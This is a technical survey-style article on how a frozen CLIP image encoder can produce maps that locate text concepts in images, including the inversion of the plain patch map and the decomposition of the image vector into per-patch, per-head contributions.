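# Locating text concepts in images with a frozen CLIP: patch contributions, modified attention and what the maps show

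## How CLIP scores an image against a text, and how a score becomes a map

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One turns an image into a vector, the other turns a piece of text into a vector, and the angle between the two vectors measures how well the text fits the image. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned pictures, with no information about where things are in them. Researchers have still found ways to get locations from the image network without changing its weights. From a photograph and the word "dog", they compute a map that should be high on the dog and low everywhere else. The simplest method gives poor results. There are several competing explanations for this, each with its own fix, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how CLIP computes its score.

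### Two encoders and a contrastive objective

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder and the text encoder each end in a linear projection into the joint space, the vector space in which CLIP compares images with texts. Write $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ for the vector of image $I$ and $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ for the vector of text $t$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

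$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

During training the encoders process a batch of $N$ pairs at a time, with $N$ = 32,768, and every image gets a score against every text. Only $N$ of the $N^2$ scores belong to true pairs. With $s_{nm}$ for the score of image $n$ against text $m$, and $\kappa$ for a learned scale factor (capped at 100), the loss is

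$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\kappa s_{nn}}}{\sum_m e^{\kappa s_{nm}}}+\log\frac{e^{\kappa s_{nn}}}{\sum_m e^{\kappa s_{mn}}}\right]$$

The first term shrinks as an image's own caption outscores the other captions in the batch, and the second shrinks as a caption's own image outscores the other images. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. A cosine of, say, 0.25 therefore has no fixed meaning such as "the object is present", and a threshold for CLIP scores has to be chosen some other way.

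To classify an image, one puts each candidate class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the resulting sentences and picks the one with the highest score. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard classification test, without using its labelled training images. The template alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, probably because single-word captions are rare in CLIP's training data. Most methods that make maps keep the template.

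### Inside the image encoder

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the type of image encoder that most of the mapping work uses. It cuts an image into squares, flattens the pixels of each square and maps them linearly to a vector, the patch token. It places one extra learned vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, in front of the patch tokens. It then adds a learned position embedding to each token, a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence.

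The usual model in this literature is ViT-B/16, the "base" size with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens and adds one class token, each with 768 entries. The tokens pass through 12 identically structured blocks, and the joint space has 512 dimensions. The larger ViT-L/14 has 24 blocks, tokens of 1,024 entries and a 16 by 16 grid of patches at the same input size.

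Let $z_i^{l-1}$ be token $i$ as it enters block $l$, with $i=0$ for the class token. The block starts with layer normalisation, which rescales each token on its own:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. We write $\tilde z_i$ for the normalised token.

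Next comes attention, the only step at which tokens exchange information. It runs in several parallel heads (12 in ViT-B/16). In each head $h$, three learned matrices turn every token into a query $q_i=W_Q^h\tilde z_i$, a key $k_i=W_K^h\tilde z_i$ and a value $v_i=W_V^h\tilde z_i$, each of length $d_h$ = 64. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key sets the weight that $j$ gets in the update of $i$:

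$$A_{ij}^{h}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one over $j$. Each head adds up the values with these weights, and an output projection maps the result back to 768 entries and sums over heads. If $W_{VO}^{h}$ stands for the value matrix followed by the head's part of the output projection, the whole attention step for token $i$ is (leaving out bias terms)

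$$a_i^{l}=\sum_{h}\sum_{j}A_{ij}^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,\tilde z_j$$

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) keeps the terms of this double sum separate for the class token, and one family of maps is based on this separation.

The block does not replace the token with $a_i^l$. It adds $a_i^l$ to the token, and then adds the output of a feed-forward block (a small two-layer network, MLP below) that acts on each token separately:

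$$\hat z_i^{l}=z_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l},\qquad z_i^{l}=\hat z_i^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^{l}\!\left(\mathrm{LN}(\hat z_i^{l})\right)$$

The token is thus a running sum, the residual stream, to which every block contributes twice. After the last block $L$, a final layer normalisation and a projection matrix $P$ turn the class token into the image vector:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_0^{L})$$

No patch token appears in this last formula. *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* (Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2024) points out that only the output at the class token's position directly influences CLIP's training. In the last block, the class token uses its query and the patch tokens' keys to weight the patch tokens' values, so the loss does shape those keys and values. But the loss does not depend on a patch's own query in that block, the attention result the patch receives or the feed-forward output that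 follows. The matrices that produce these are trained through the class token, which also uses them.

*A Survey on Training-free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Kombol, Martinović and Šegvić, 2025) argues that the class token gets its content by mixing patch tokens, so the patch tokens must carry relevant content too. Hajimiri and colleagues stress, however, that the final patch tokens were never trained for pixel-level prediction.

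The architecture also doesn't guarantee that a patch token still represents its own patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the attention-weighted distance between a patch and the places it draws on, averaged over 128 images. In the second half of the network, most heads drew on the whole image. They used transformers they had trained for classification, not CLIP, though CLIP's transformer blocks have the same design.

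### The plain map

The simplest map treats every final patch token as if it were the class token. It sends each one through the same final normalisation and projection and compares the result with the text vector:

$$s_i(t)=\cos\!\left(P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i^{L}),\;M_{\text{text}}(t)\right),\qquad i=1,\dots,196$$

The 196 scores are put back in their 14 by 14 grid, and bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the image. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) still uses these steps of projection, cosine similarity and upsampling. The idea dates back at least to *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021), which considers taking dense features from CLIP's unmodified last attention layer before proposing a modified version, MaskCLIP.

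The map takes little compute, since one pass of the image encoder serves any number of texts and each further text requires 196 dot products. It is coarse because each score covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and interpolation smooths the edges without adding detail. CLIP's training also doesn't guarantee that the map will work. The matrix $P$ was trained to project class tokens, and *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) notes that CLIP was never trained to produce good two-dimensional feature maps. In practice, the plain map is noisy and often gives the background higher scores than the object.

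### One named concept, or a label for every pixel

Papers on the subject use maps for two different tasks, and a result on one says little about the other.

The first task is to outline a concept that is already known to be in the image. Gandelsman and colleagues do this on ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 ImageNet validation images with hand-drawn outlines. For each image, they compute a map for the name of its class and apply a threshold, counting everything above it as object and everything below it as background.

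The second task is open-vocabulary semantic segmentation. Given a list of class names, one computes a map for each and assigns every pixel the class with the highest score there. "Open-vocabulary" means the list can contain any words.

The two tasks punish different faults. Suppose that a score has three parts,

$$s_i(t)=a_i+b_t+r_i(t)$$

where $a_i$ depends only on the patch, $b_t$ only on the text, and $r_i(t)$ on both. With a single concept, $b_t$ raises or lowers the whole map and a suitable threshold absorbs it, while $a_i$ distorts the outline. With a list of classes, $a_i$ is the same for every candidate at that patch and drops out of the comparison, while $b_t$ gives one class an advantage across the whole image. A method that removes $a_i$ may therefore sharpen the outlines of single objects considerably and not change one label in the second task.

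### Measures of agreement

If an object fills 40 of an image's 196 cells and a map marks 50 cells, 30 of them on the object, then 20 marked cells are wrong and 10 object cells are unmarked. Real evaluations count pixels, but the arithmetic is the same.

Pixel accuracy is the share of cells with the right label. Here, 30 object cells and 136 background cells out of 196 are labeled correctly, which gives 85%. This measure overstates the quality of maps of small objects, since a map that marks nothing would still score 80%.

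Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover together. For the object this gives 30 / (30 + 20 + 10) = 50%, and for the background 136 / 166 = 82%. The mean over classes, mIoU, is 66%. The empty map gets 0% for the object and 80% for the background, so its mIoU is 40%. A two-class score in the forties can therefore be little better than an empty map's. With many classes, the mean covers all of them, usually after pooling each class's pixels across the whole test set, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

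Average precision needs no threshold. To compute it, we rank all pixels by score, go down the ranking, and at each object pixel record what share of the pixels so far lies on the object. Average precision is the mean of these shares. Random scores would give about 20% here, because the object covers about 20% of the picture. Pointing accuracy is a cruder measure. It is the share of test cases in which the highest point of the map falls on the object, and it ignores the rest of the map.

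### Test sets, and scores that do not compare

Most papers on labelling every pixel use the same six datasets, two of them in two versions. The mIoU values below, in percent, are for unmodified CLIP with ViT-B/16 and come from two papers. Kombol and colleagues took theirs from an earlier paper's evaluation.

| Test set | Classes | Background class | Hajimiri and colleagues | Kombol and colleagues |
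|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 21 | yes | 18.6 | 18.8 |
| PASCAL VOC, no background | 20 | no | 49.1 | 49.4 |
| PASCAL Context | 60 | yes | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| PASCAL Context, no background | 59 | no | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| COCO-Object | 81 | yes | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 | no | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 19 | no | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| ADE20K | 150 | no | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The same model scores 30 points higher on PASCAL VOC when the background class is removed. The evaluation then skips background pixels, so a "dog" label that spills onto the lawn isn't counted as an error. When the class is kept, CLIP needs a rule for predicting it, because "background" describes nothing in particular. *CLIP-DINOiser* mentions adding the word as one more query. Other methods, according to Kombol and colleagues, list typical background things such as sky, wall and grass, which causes errors when the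 dataset has its own class for sky. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* applies a threshold to the scores on VOC, tries a range of thresholds and reports the best result. That result is an upper bound, because the threshold was chosen using the true masks. The two columns of the table differ by at most 0.3 points on every dataset without a background class, but by 2.1 points on Context and 1.6 on COCO-Object when the class is included.

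Papers also differ in input resolution and in whether they split the image into windows, so a difference of a few points between them may have nothing to do with the methods they propose. Hajimiri and colleagues resize images to a shorter side of 336 pixels (560 for Cityscapes) and slide a window of 224 by 224 pixels across in steps of 112. A square image then takes four passes and yields a grid of 21 by 21 cells instead of 14 by 14. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* encodes the entire image in one pass, so the position embeddings have to be stretched to a grid size that CLIP wasn't trained on. Windows keep the input at the size used in training, but each pass covers only part of the scene.

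Many papers also clean up their masks with an algorithm that moves region borders towards edges in the image. This step raises the VOC score of Hajimiri and colleagues' modified CLIP from 58.9 to 64.1, a larger gain than many changes to the model itself bring.

### What "training-free" allows

A training-free method uses published weights unchanged. It may change the computation, for example by dropping a block, computing the attention weights differently or reading out an earlier layer, but it may not fit any parameters to pixel masks, boxes or additional image-text pairs. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* produces training-free maps, but it also proposes using them as labels to train a separate segmentation network, which is not training-free.

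Researchers disagree about whether these methods may use a second pretrained model. Kombol and colleagues include methods that take outlines from other vision networks or from image generators, since these involve no new training. Hajimiri and colleagues object that such models bring in their own weights and data, which makes comparison with CLIP-only methods unfair. The distinction hardly matters to a practitioner who only needs masks. But their objection is right if the question is what CLIP itself encodes about location, because a good outline may come entirely from the other model. The same caution applies to hyperparameters, which some methods set separately for each dataset, because a method that chooses its settings on labelled images uses some information from the labels even if the network is frozen.

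## What goes wrong in the plain map: inversion and noise

In a plain map for the word "dog", the lawn around the dog often scores higher than the dog, a fault called inversion. The other common fault is noise, which is isolated spots of high score in places unrelated to the word. The two faults need different repairs, because reversing the scores would fix a clean inversion but would only turn stray bright spots into stray dark ones.

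*Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported the inversion and proposed a remedy, ECLIP. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same team, described both inversion and noise and proposed another remedy, CLIP Surgery.

The evidence for noise comes mostly from looking at maps. In the ECLIP paper, Li and colleagues found the noise more obvious on finer grids, with the 14 by 14 maps of ViT-B/16 looking less smooth than the 7 by 7 maps of ViT-B/32. Some of the noise may come from how people display the maps. Both papers rescale each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Every map then has a brightest point, even if the word fits nothing in the picture, and a tiny difference in cosine can look like a strong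 response.

### Mean score contrast

Overlap measures such as IoU can't reveal an inversion. They never fall below zero, and a low value may just mean that the map is uninformative. The ECLIP paper therefore introduces mean score contrast. For one image and one concept, let $G$ be the set of pixels inside the human outline, $\bar G$ the remaining pixels and $M_i$ the rescaled score of pixel $i$. The contrast is the average score on the object minus the average score off it:

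$$c=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}M_i-\frac{1}{|\bar G|}\sum_{i\in\bar G}M_i$$

If the dog averages 0.35 and the rest of the picture 0.55, $c$ is −0.20, or −20%. The mean score contrast is the average of $c$ over the images of each class, then over classes. It can range from −100% to 100%, and a negative value means the map is inverted on average.

In the CLIP Surgery paper, Li and colleagues measured the plain maps of five CLIP image encoders. Two of these are ResNets, which are convolutional networks and use the cells of the last feature grid in place of patch tokens. The values are in percent.

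| Encoder | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.50 | −27.88 | −14.02 | −19.17 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.30 | −23.48 | −9.90 | −17.31 |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.86 | −24.06 | −17.68 | −21.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.84 | −19.86 | −16.73 | −23.37 |
| ViT-L/14 | −18.34 | −24.42 | −20.26 | −27.51 |

All twenty values are negative. The larger transformer does better than the smaller ones only on ImageNet-S50, by a small margin. ImageNet-S50 has 752 images from 50 classes, with one class label per image.

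With ViT-B/16 on VOC 2012, the plain map's mIoU is 17.36 for outlining concepts known to be in the image, not for labelling every pixel. This score may contain very little information about location. In the ECLIP paper, Li and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.01 on every image and kept the best one. With an inverted map, the best threshold often marks nearly the whole picture, and the IoU is then the object's share of the picture. That would explain why the VOC mIoU in that paper stays between 17.3 and 18.0 for all five encoders while the contrast varies from −18.6% to −27.1%.

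Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) also found this inversion in *TraceCLIP*, using bounding boxes instead of outlines. They compared final patch tokens with the names of the objects in COCO's validation images. The average score was lower inside the box than outside it, by 0.042 with ViT-B/16 and 0.048 with ViT-L/14. These are apparently raw similarities, so they aren't comparable with the percentages above. The highest-scoring patch fell inside the box for only 19.9% of objects with ViT-B/16 and 14.0% with ViT-L/14. They also averaged the patch tokens inside each box and picked the closest category name, which was right 11.3% of the time with ViT-B/16 and 8.7% with ViT-L/14.

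### Older explanation methods

Researchers had methods for finding the pixels behind a network's output before CLIP existed, and one could hope that these would avoid the problem. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score with respect to a late layer's features, uses it to weight the feature channels, and adds them up. gScoreCAM uses gradients to select channels, then weights each one by CLIP's score for a correspondingly masked image. Bi-Modal combines attention weights with gradients. pLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the score backwards through the network according to how much each unit contributed. The CLIP Surgery paper compares them on ViT-B/16:

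| Map | Contrast, ImageNet-S50 | mIoU, ImageNet-S50 | Contrast, VOC 2012 | mIoU, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | −18.84 | 27.87 | −19.86 | 17.36 |
| Grad-CAM | −11.05 | 28.59 | −14.51 | 17.90 |
| gScoreCAM | 7.47 | 24.75 | 1.59 | 11.33 |
| Bi-Modal | 6.77 | 43.37 | 6.76 | 30.64 |
| pLRP | 10.33 | 46.76 | 8.88 | 31.73 |
| RCLIP (plain map reversed) | 16.14 | 48.00 | 18.51 | 37.36 |

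Grad-CAM is negative on all four datasets with this encoder and barely above zero on ResNet-50. Bi-Modal and pLRP are weakly positive throughout, probably because they trace the score back through the class token's attention, whereas Grad-CAM still builds its map from late patch features. gScoreCAM depends heavily on the architecture. On ResNet-50 it reaches a contrast of 33.69% and an mIoU of 48.53 on VOC, far above its results in the table.

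### Turning the map upside down

RCLIP, the last row of the table, is a by-product of the ECLIP paper that only replaces each rescaled score $M_i$ with $1-M_i$. It needs no training or gradients, yet on ViT-B/16 it beats the four older methods in both contrast and mIoU on all four datasets. The inversion raises mIoU on ImageNet-S50 from 27.87 to 48.00 (27.94 to 47.38 in the ECLIP paper), so the plain map does contain location information, but with the wrong sign.

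Reversing a map should change only the sign of its contrast, as it does for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50 (−26.50 to 26.50). For ViT-B/16 on the same dataset, the values are −18.84 and 16.14, so the two rows can't come from exactly the same maps. The small discrepancy hardly matters compared with a 20-point gain in mIoU.

A more serious reservation is that the gain doesn't show whether the location depends on the text. If background patches scored high for every text, the reversed maps for "dog" and "sofa" would look alike, but they could still score well on images with a single labelled class.

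Reversing the raw scores is also useless for labelling every pixel, because it would give each pixel the class name that fits it worst. Unmodified CLIP reaches an mIoU of about 49% on VOC without the background class, which suggests that it often ranks the class names correctly for a pixel even when it ranks the places in the image wrongly for a given name.

The reversed ranking is useful in vision-language models such as LLaVA, which pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model. Dropping most of these tokens saves computation, and the ranking can help choose which to keep. *AnchorPrune* (2026) tests both directions, keeping 32 of LLaVA's 576 tokens. Favouring patches with low rather than high similarity to the text raises the score from 74.2 to 85.3 on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in the image. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, the score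 barely changes (53.7 to 54.2). The paper does not claim that CLIP's similarities are inverted everywhere.

### Pooling, and what later work makes of it

In the ECLIP paper, Li and colleagues attribute the inversion to pooling, the step that condenses many patch tokens into one vector. CLIP uses attention pooling, which amounts to a weighted average over patches. To test alternatives, they froze CLIP's weights and, for each type of pooling, trained a new pair of projections into a joint space on about 3 million captioned images. The contrast was −13.86% with attention pooling, −4.11% with plain averaging and +16.67% with max pooling, which takes the largest value of each channel (each entry of the vector) over all patches. Max pooling also raised mIoU from 17.90 to 35.45.

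Better image features did not correct the inversion. With an encoder initialised from DINO, a network trained on images without labels or captions, attention followed objects much better but the map remained inverted.

Their account of how pooling produces the inversion is less convincing. For each of the 512 channels, they found the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. In an average of 194 channels, this patch switched between object and background when attention pooling replaced max pooling. They call this "semantic shift" and consider it the cause of the inversion. But the patch closest to a maximum is by definition where the channel peaks, while the patch closest to an average can lie almost anywhere. The counting method would therefore produce some of these switches by itself, and the counts don't explain why averaging makes the contrast negative instead of zero.

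ECLIP combines max pooling with a mask from DINO's attention during training. It reaches an mIoU of 58.59 on ImageNet-S50 with ViT-B/16, but it requires training new projections. The CLIP Surgery paper attributes the inversion to the attention layers rather than to pooling, and shows that value-value attention makes the contrast positive with CLIP's original projections. Pooling may have shaped the weights, but value-value attention can undo the inversion without retraining.

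Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, provide a better test of pooling because they trained the encoder as well. With attention pooling, their CLIP-style ViT-B/16 scored 10.7 on VOC segmentation and 55.8% on ImageNet classification. With max pooling, it scored 71.9 and 53.1%. Classification accuracy therefore fell by less than three points, although Li and colleagues had expected max pooling to ruin recognition in a model trained from scratch. Averaging all the patches gave a VOC score of only 13.5. These results support the claim that pooling over everything during training harms the patch tokens.

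Shi and colleagues attribute the inversion to what they call lazy aggregation. Training rewards only a correct description of the whole image, most patches are background, and attention lets any patch absorb information from any other, so the network can store the meaning of the image in background patches. They ranked the patches of a label-trained transformer by similarity to its class token and found that most of the top-ranked patches were background. Hiding more than half of the patches, starting from the top, did not reduce accuracy, while hiding the bottom ones reduced it sharply. The model evidently still needed the object as input. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the share of images in which the top patch fell on the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

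This account fits transformers better than ResNets. CLIP's ResNets have no attention between positions until their final pooling layer, yet their text maps are at least as inverted on VOC as those of ViT-B/16. Shi and colleagues find that the top-scoring position falls on the object more often in a CLIP ResNet than in a CLIP transformer (53.9% against 39.8%). However, they compare each position with the image's own global vector, not with a text, so the two findings needn't conflict.

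In *CLIP Tricks You*, Lee and Choi (2026) ranked the 576 patch tokens of ViT-L/14 by similarity to phrases describing particular objects, and the tokens on the described object clustered near the bottom. They argue that CLIP's loss aligns only the global image and text vectors, and that each patch receives a gradient roughly in proportion to how much the class token attends to it, so object patches would receive too little gradient. This would happen only if the class token attended more to the background than to the object, and their argument doesn't explain why it should.

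They also blame the text encoder. In its last layer, the token that becomes the text vector gives 0.68 of its attention to the start-of-text marker and only 0.14 to the words that describe the object. But attention in one layer doesn't reliably show what a vector contains, and CLIP's text vectors are good enough to classify ImageNet. A vague text vector would also affect the comparison with every patch, not just those on the object.

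### Newer encoders

The inversion also occurs with weights other than OpenAI's. Lee and Choi found the same low ranks in MetaCLIP, which keeps CLIP's design but improves its training data, and in the first SigLIP, Google's variant with a loss computed separately for each image-text pair.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the plain map is inverted for SigLIP 2. This model has no class token, so the plain map needs a new definition. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) describes a pooling head in which a learned query attends to the final patch tokens and a small network turns the result into the image vector. One can make a map by sending each patch through this head separately, with an attention weight of 1. Lee and Choi tested for inversion only indirectly. They kept 244 of 729 patch tokens in a segmentation model built on SigLIP 2, partly by choosing those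 least similar to the text, and scored 75.7 on average, against 73.9 for the better of two other selection methods. But they had to use substitutes for both global vectors, and they didn't compare against a version that favours the most similar tokens.

Weak alignment between patches and texts does persist. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports it for SigLIP 2 and for TIPS, another recent Google encoder, and notes that the largest models often do worse than smaller ones. The largest TIPS model scores 11.4 mIoU on PASCAL Context without background, while a smaller model trained to imitate it scores 33.5. The imitation loss covers every visible patch token. When Cao and colleagues hid 75% of the patches during this kind of training, the score fell from 31.4 to 16.0. These mIoU scores don't measure inversion, but they support the view that patch tokens align poorly with texts because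 nothing in training requires them to.

### The explanations on offer

Pooling and lazy aggregation concern how training could have produced the faults. For a network that is already frozen, researchers have proposed several other explanations, some of them compatible:

- The final patch tokens are the wrong place to look, because the location is in the terms that the patches add to the image vector.
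- The last layer's attention mixes unrelated regions, and *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* likewise traces noise to attention that lands off the object.
- The residual stream and the feed-forward blocks bring in the noise; in Liu and colleagues' measurements on ViT-B/16, the last attention output alone has a gap of +0.091 between inside and outside the box, which becomes −0.043 after the residual addition.
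- A few outlier tokens spread image-wide information, such as the "global patches" in *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024), which attract strong attention from every other patch.
- Part of the noise is common to all texts, since Li and colleagues found very similar spots in the map for an empty text.
- CLIP can name a region but can't outline it, so the outline has to come from another vision model.

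## First view: the image vector is a sum over patches, so its terms show the location

CLIP's score depends only on the final class token, a running sum that every block adds to. Much of that sum comes from particular patches through attention, so one can group the additions by patch and compare each patch's share with the text. On this view, the plain map fails because it uses the wrong vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues worked out the sum for CLIP's vision transformers, and Liu and colleagues used the same terms to build TraceCLIP, a method for labelling every pixel.

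### One vector per patch

Leave out the final layer normalisation for a moment. The class token starts as $z_0^0$, and each block $l$ adds an attention result $a_0^l$ and a feed-forward output, here $m_0^l$. The projection $P$ is linear, so it applies to each addition separately:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P z_0^0+\sum_{l}P a_0^l+\sum_{l}P m_0^l$$

The attention result is itself a sum over heads and source tokens. With $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ for the weight that the class token gives to token $i$ in head $h$ (the $A_{0i}^{l,h}$ of the first section), the middle term becomes

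$$\sum_l P a_0^l=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,\tilde z_i^{\,l-1}$$

Each $c_{i,l,h}$ is a vector in the joint space. It is the direct contribution of token $i$ through one head of one layer. With ViT-B/16 there are 28,368 such vectors for one image (12 layers × 12 heads × 197 tokens). Adding them up over layers and heads leaves one vector per patch, and its dot product with the text vector is the patch's score:

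$$c_i=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{i,l,h},\qquad s_i(t)=\langle c_i,\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle$$

The decomposition is exact so far. The scores of all patches, plus the terms for the class token and the feed-forward blocks, add up to the dot product of the image and text vectors, which is CLIP's score before division by the vectors' lengths. The scores in a plain map don't add up to anything in particular.

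The attention weights depend nonlinearly on the image. The decomposition treats the weights the network computed for this image as fixed and splits only the weighted sum that follows.

### A small example

Suppose the model has one layer with one head, and the image has three patches, showing a dog's head, the lawn and the dog's tail. The text score in the table is the dot product of $P W_{VO}\tilde z_i$ with the vector for "dog", before any attention weight is applied.

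| Patch | Attention weight | Text score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Lawn | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Dog's tail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The three contributions add up to 0.25. The head contributes more than the total, the lawn subtracts a little, and the tail adds almost nothing. Even if the tail matched the word as well as the head does, it would contribute only 0.05, a sixth of the head's contribution. A patch needs both a good match and a high attention weight to show up, so these maps tend to show the parts of an object that the class token attends to rather than the object's full outline.

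The attention weights are also the same for every text, because the image encoder never receives the text. With a single head, the weight multiplies the scores of all classes at a patch by the same positive number, so it can't change which class scores highest there. It can therefore help a lot in outlining a named concept without helping to label every pixel. With several heads, the weights can change which class scores highest, because they determine how much each head contributes at that patch.

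### Layer normalisation and the average map

The final layer normalisation isn't linear, because it divides by the spread of the class token's entries. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore record the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ when the image passes through the network. With those two numbers fixed, the step is only a scaling by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ followed by a constant shift. They merge the scaling into $P$ and divide the shift equally among all the terms $c_{i,l,h}$. Both recorded numbers are the same for every patch of the image, so they rescale or shift the whole map without changing the order of the patches. The equal split is a convention, and subtracting from each term the mean of its own entries would give the same total but a slightly different share for each patch. The normalisation at the start of each block doesn't need this treatment, since $\tilde z_i$ already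 includes it.

Before they threshold a map, Gandelsman and colleagues also subtract the average of the maps for all ImageNet class descriptions. Because the dot product is linear, this is the same as subtracting the average text vector from the text vector in question:

$$s_i(t)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_i(t_k)=\Big\langle c_i,\;M_{\text{text}}(t)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}M_{\text{text}}(t_k)\Big\rangle$$

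Subtracting a patch's average score over all classes removes the part of the score that is the same for every text. If a dog patch scores 0.30 for "dog" and averages 0.20 over all classes, 0.10 remains. A lawn patch that scores 0.25 for "dog" and averages 0.24 keeps only 0.01. The two patches' scores are close before the subtraction and differ by a factor of ten after it. The paper mentions this step only in a footnote and gives no segmentation score without it, so it isn't clear how much of the method's accuracy depends on it.

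### Which terms one can leave out

The sum also contains terms that belong to no patch: the class token's starting value, the feed-forward outputs, and what the class token contributes by attending to itself. If these terms determined the score, a map of the patches would explain little of it. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this with mean-ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images, here ImageNet's validation set, and so removes the information specific to each image. They then measured how far classification accuracy fell. They used OpenCLIP models, which are versions of CLIP trained on the public LAION-2B data. The values are accuracies in percent.

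| Model | Unchanged | Feed-forward terms averaged | Class token's own term averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Averaging all the feed-forward terms lowers accuracy by between one and just over three points. The early attention layers matter just as little, since accuracy hardly changed when Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the direct contributions of every attention layer except the last four. It dropped sharply once they averaged those four as well. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) also reports that the largest direct effects in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 come from its last few attention layers.

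These results justify a map built from late attention terms, but they don't show that the rest of the model is unimportant. Mean-ablation keeps the average of a term, so a small drop in accuracy means that the term barely varies between images in ways that matter for the class. The term may still be large and raise or lower every score. The ablation also removes only what a layer adds directly to the class token, so the early layers still produce the patch tokens that the late layers use.

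### Separate heads

Summing the vectors $c_{i,l,h}$ over patches gives one vector per head for each image. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan to find out what the heads respond to. It starts with 3,498 image descriptions, most generated by ChatGPT, and collects a head's vectors for many images. It then picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variance in these vectors, removes that direction from the data, and repeats.

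Some of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 are quite specialised. One head's top descriptions are all about colours, another's about shapes, and a third's about the number of objects. The descriptions capture most of what the heads contribute. When Gandelsman and colleagues reduced every late head's output to 60 text directions and averaged all other terms, accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the full model. This result is also the clearest evidence that the late attention terms are enough for classification.

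One can also draw a separate map for each head. For a head that specialises in places, the map for the direction "Photo taken in Paris, France" highlights the patches with the Eiffel Tower. The usual map adds up all heads, so a map for "dog" mixes evidence about the animal with evidence about textures, colours and typical settings. Many heads have no clear speciality, as the paper acknowledges, so one can't separate this evidence just by keeping the "object" heads.

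### Outlining a single object

On ImageNet-Segmentation, the patch contributions beat the older explanation methods on all three measures. In the table, "raw attention" means the class token's attention weights, computed without any text. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's 2021 method combines relevance propagation with gradients.

| Map | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |
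| Grad-CAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| Patch contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |

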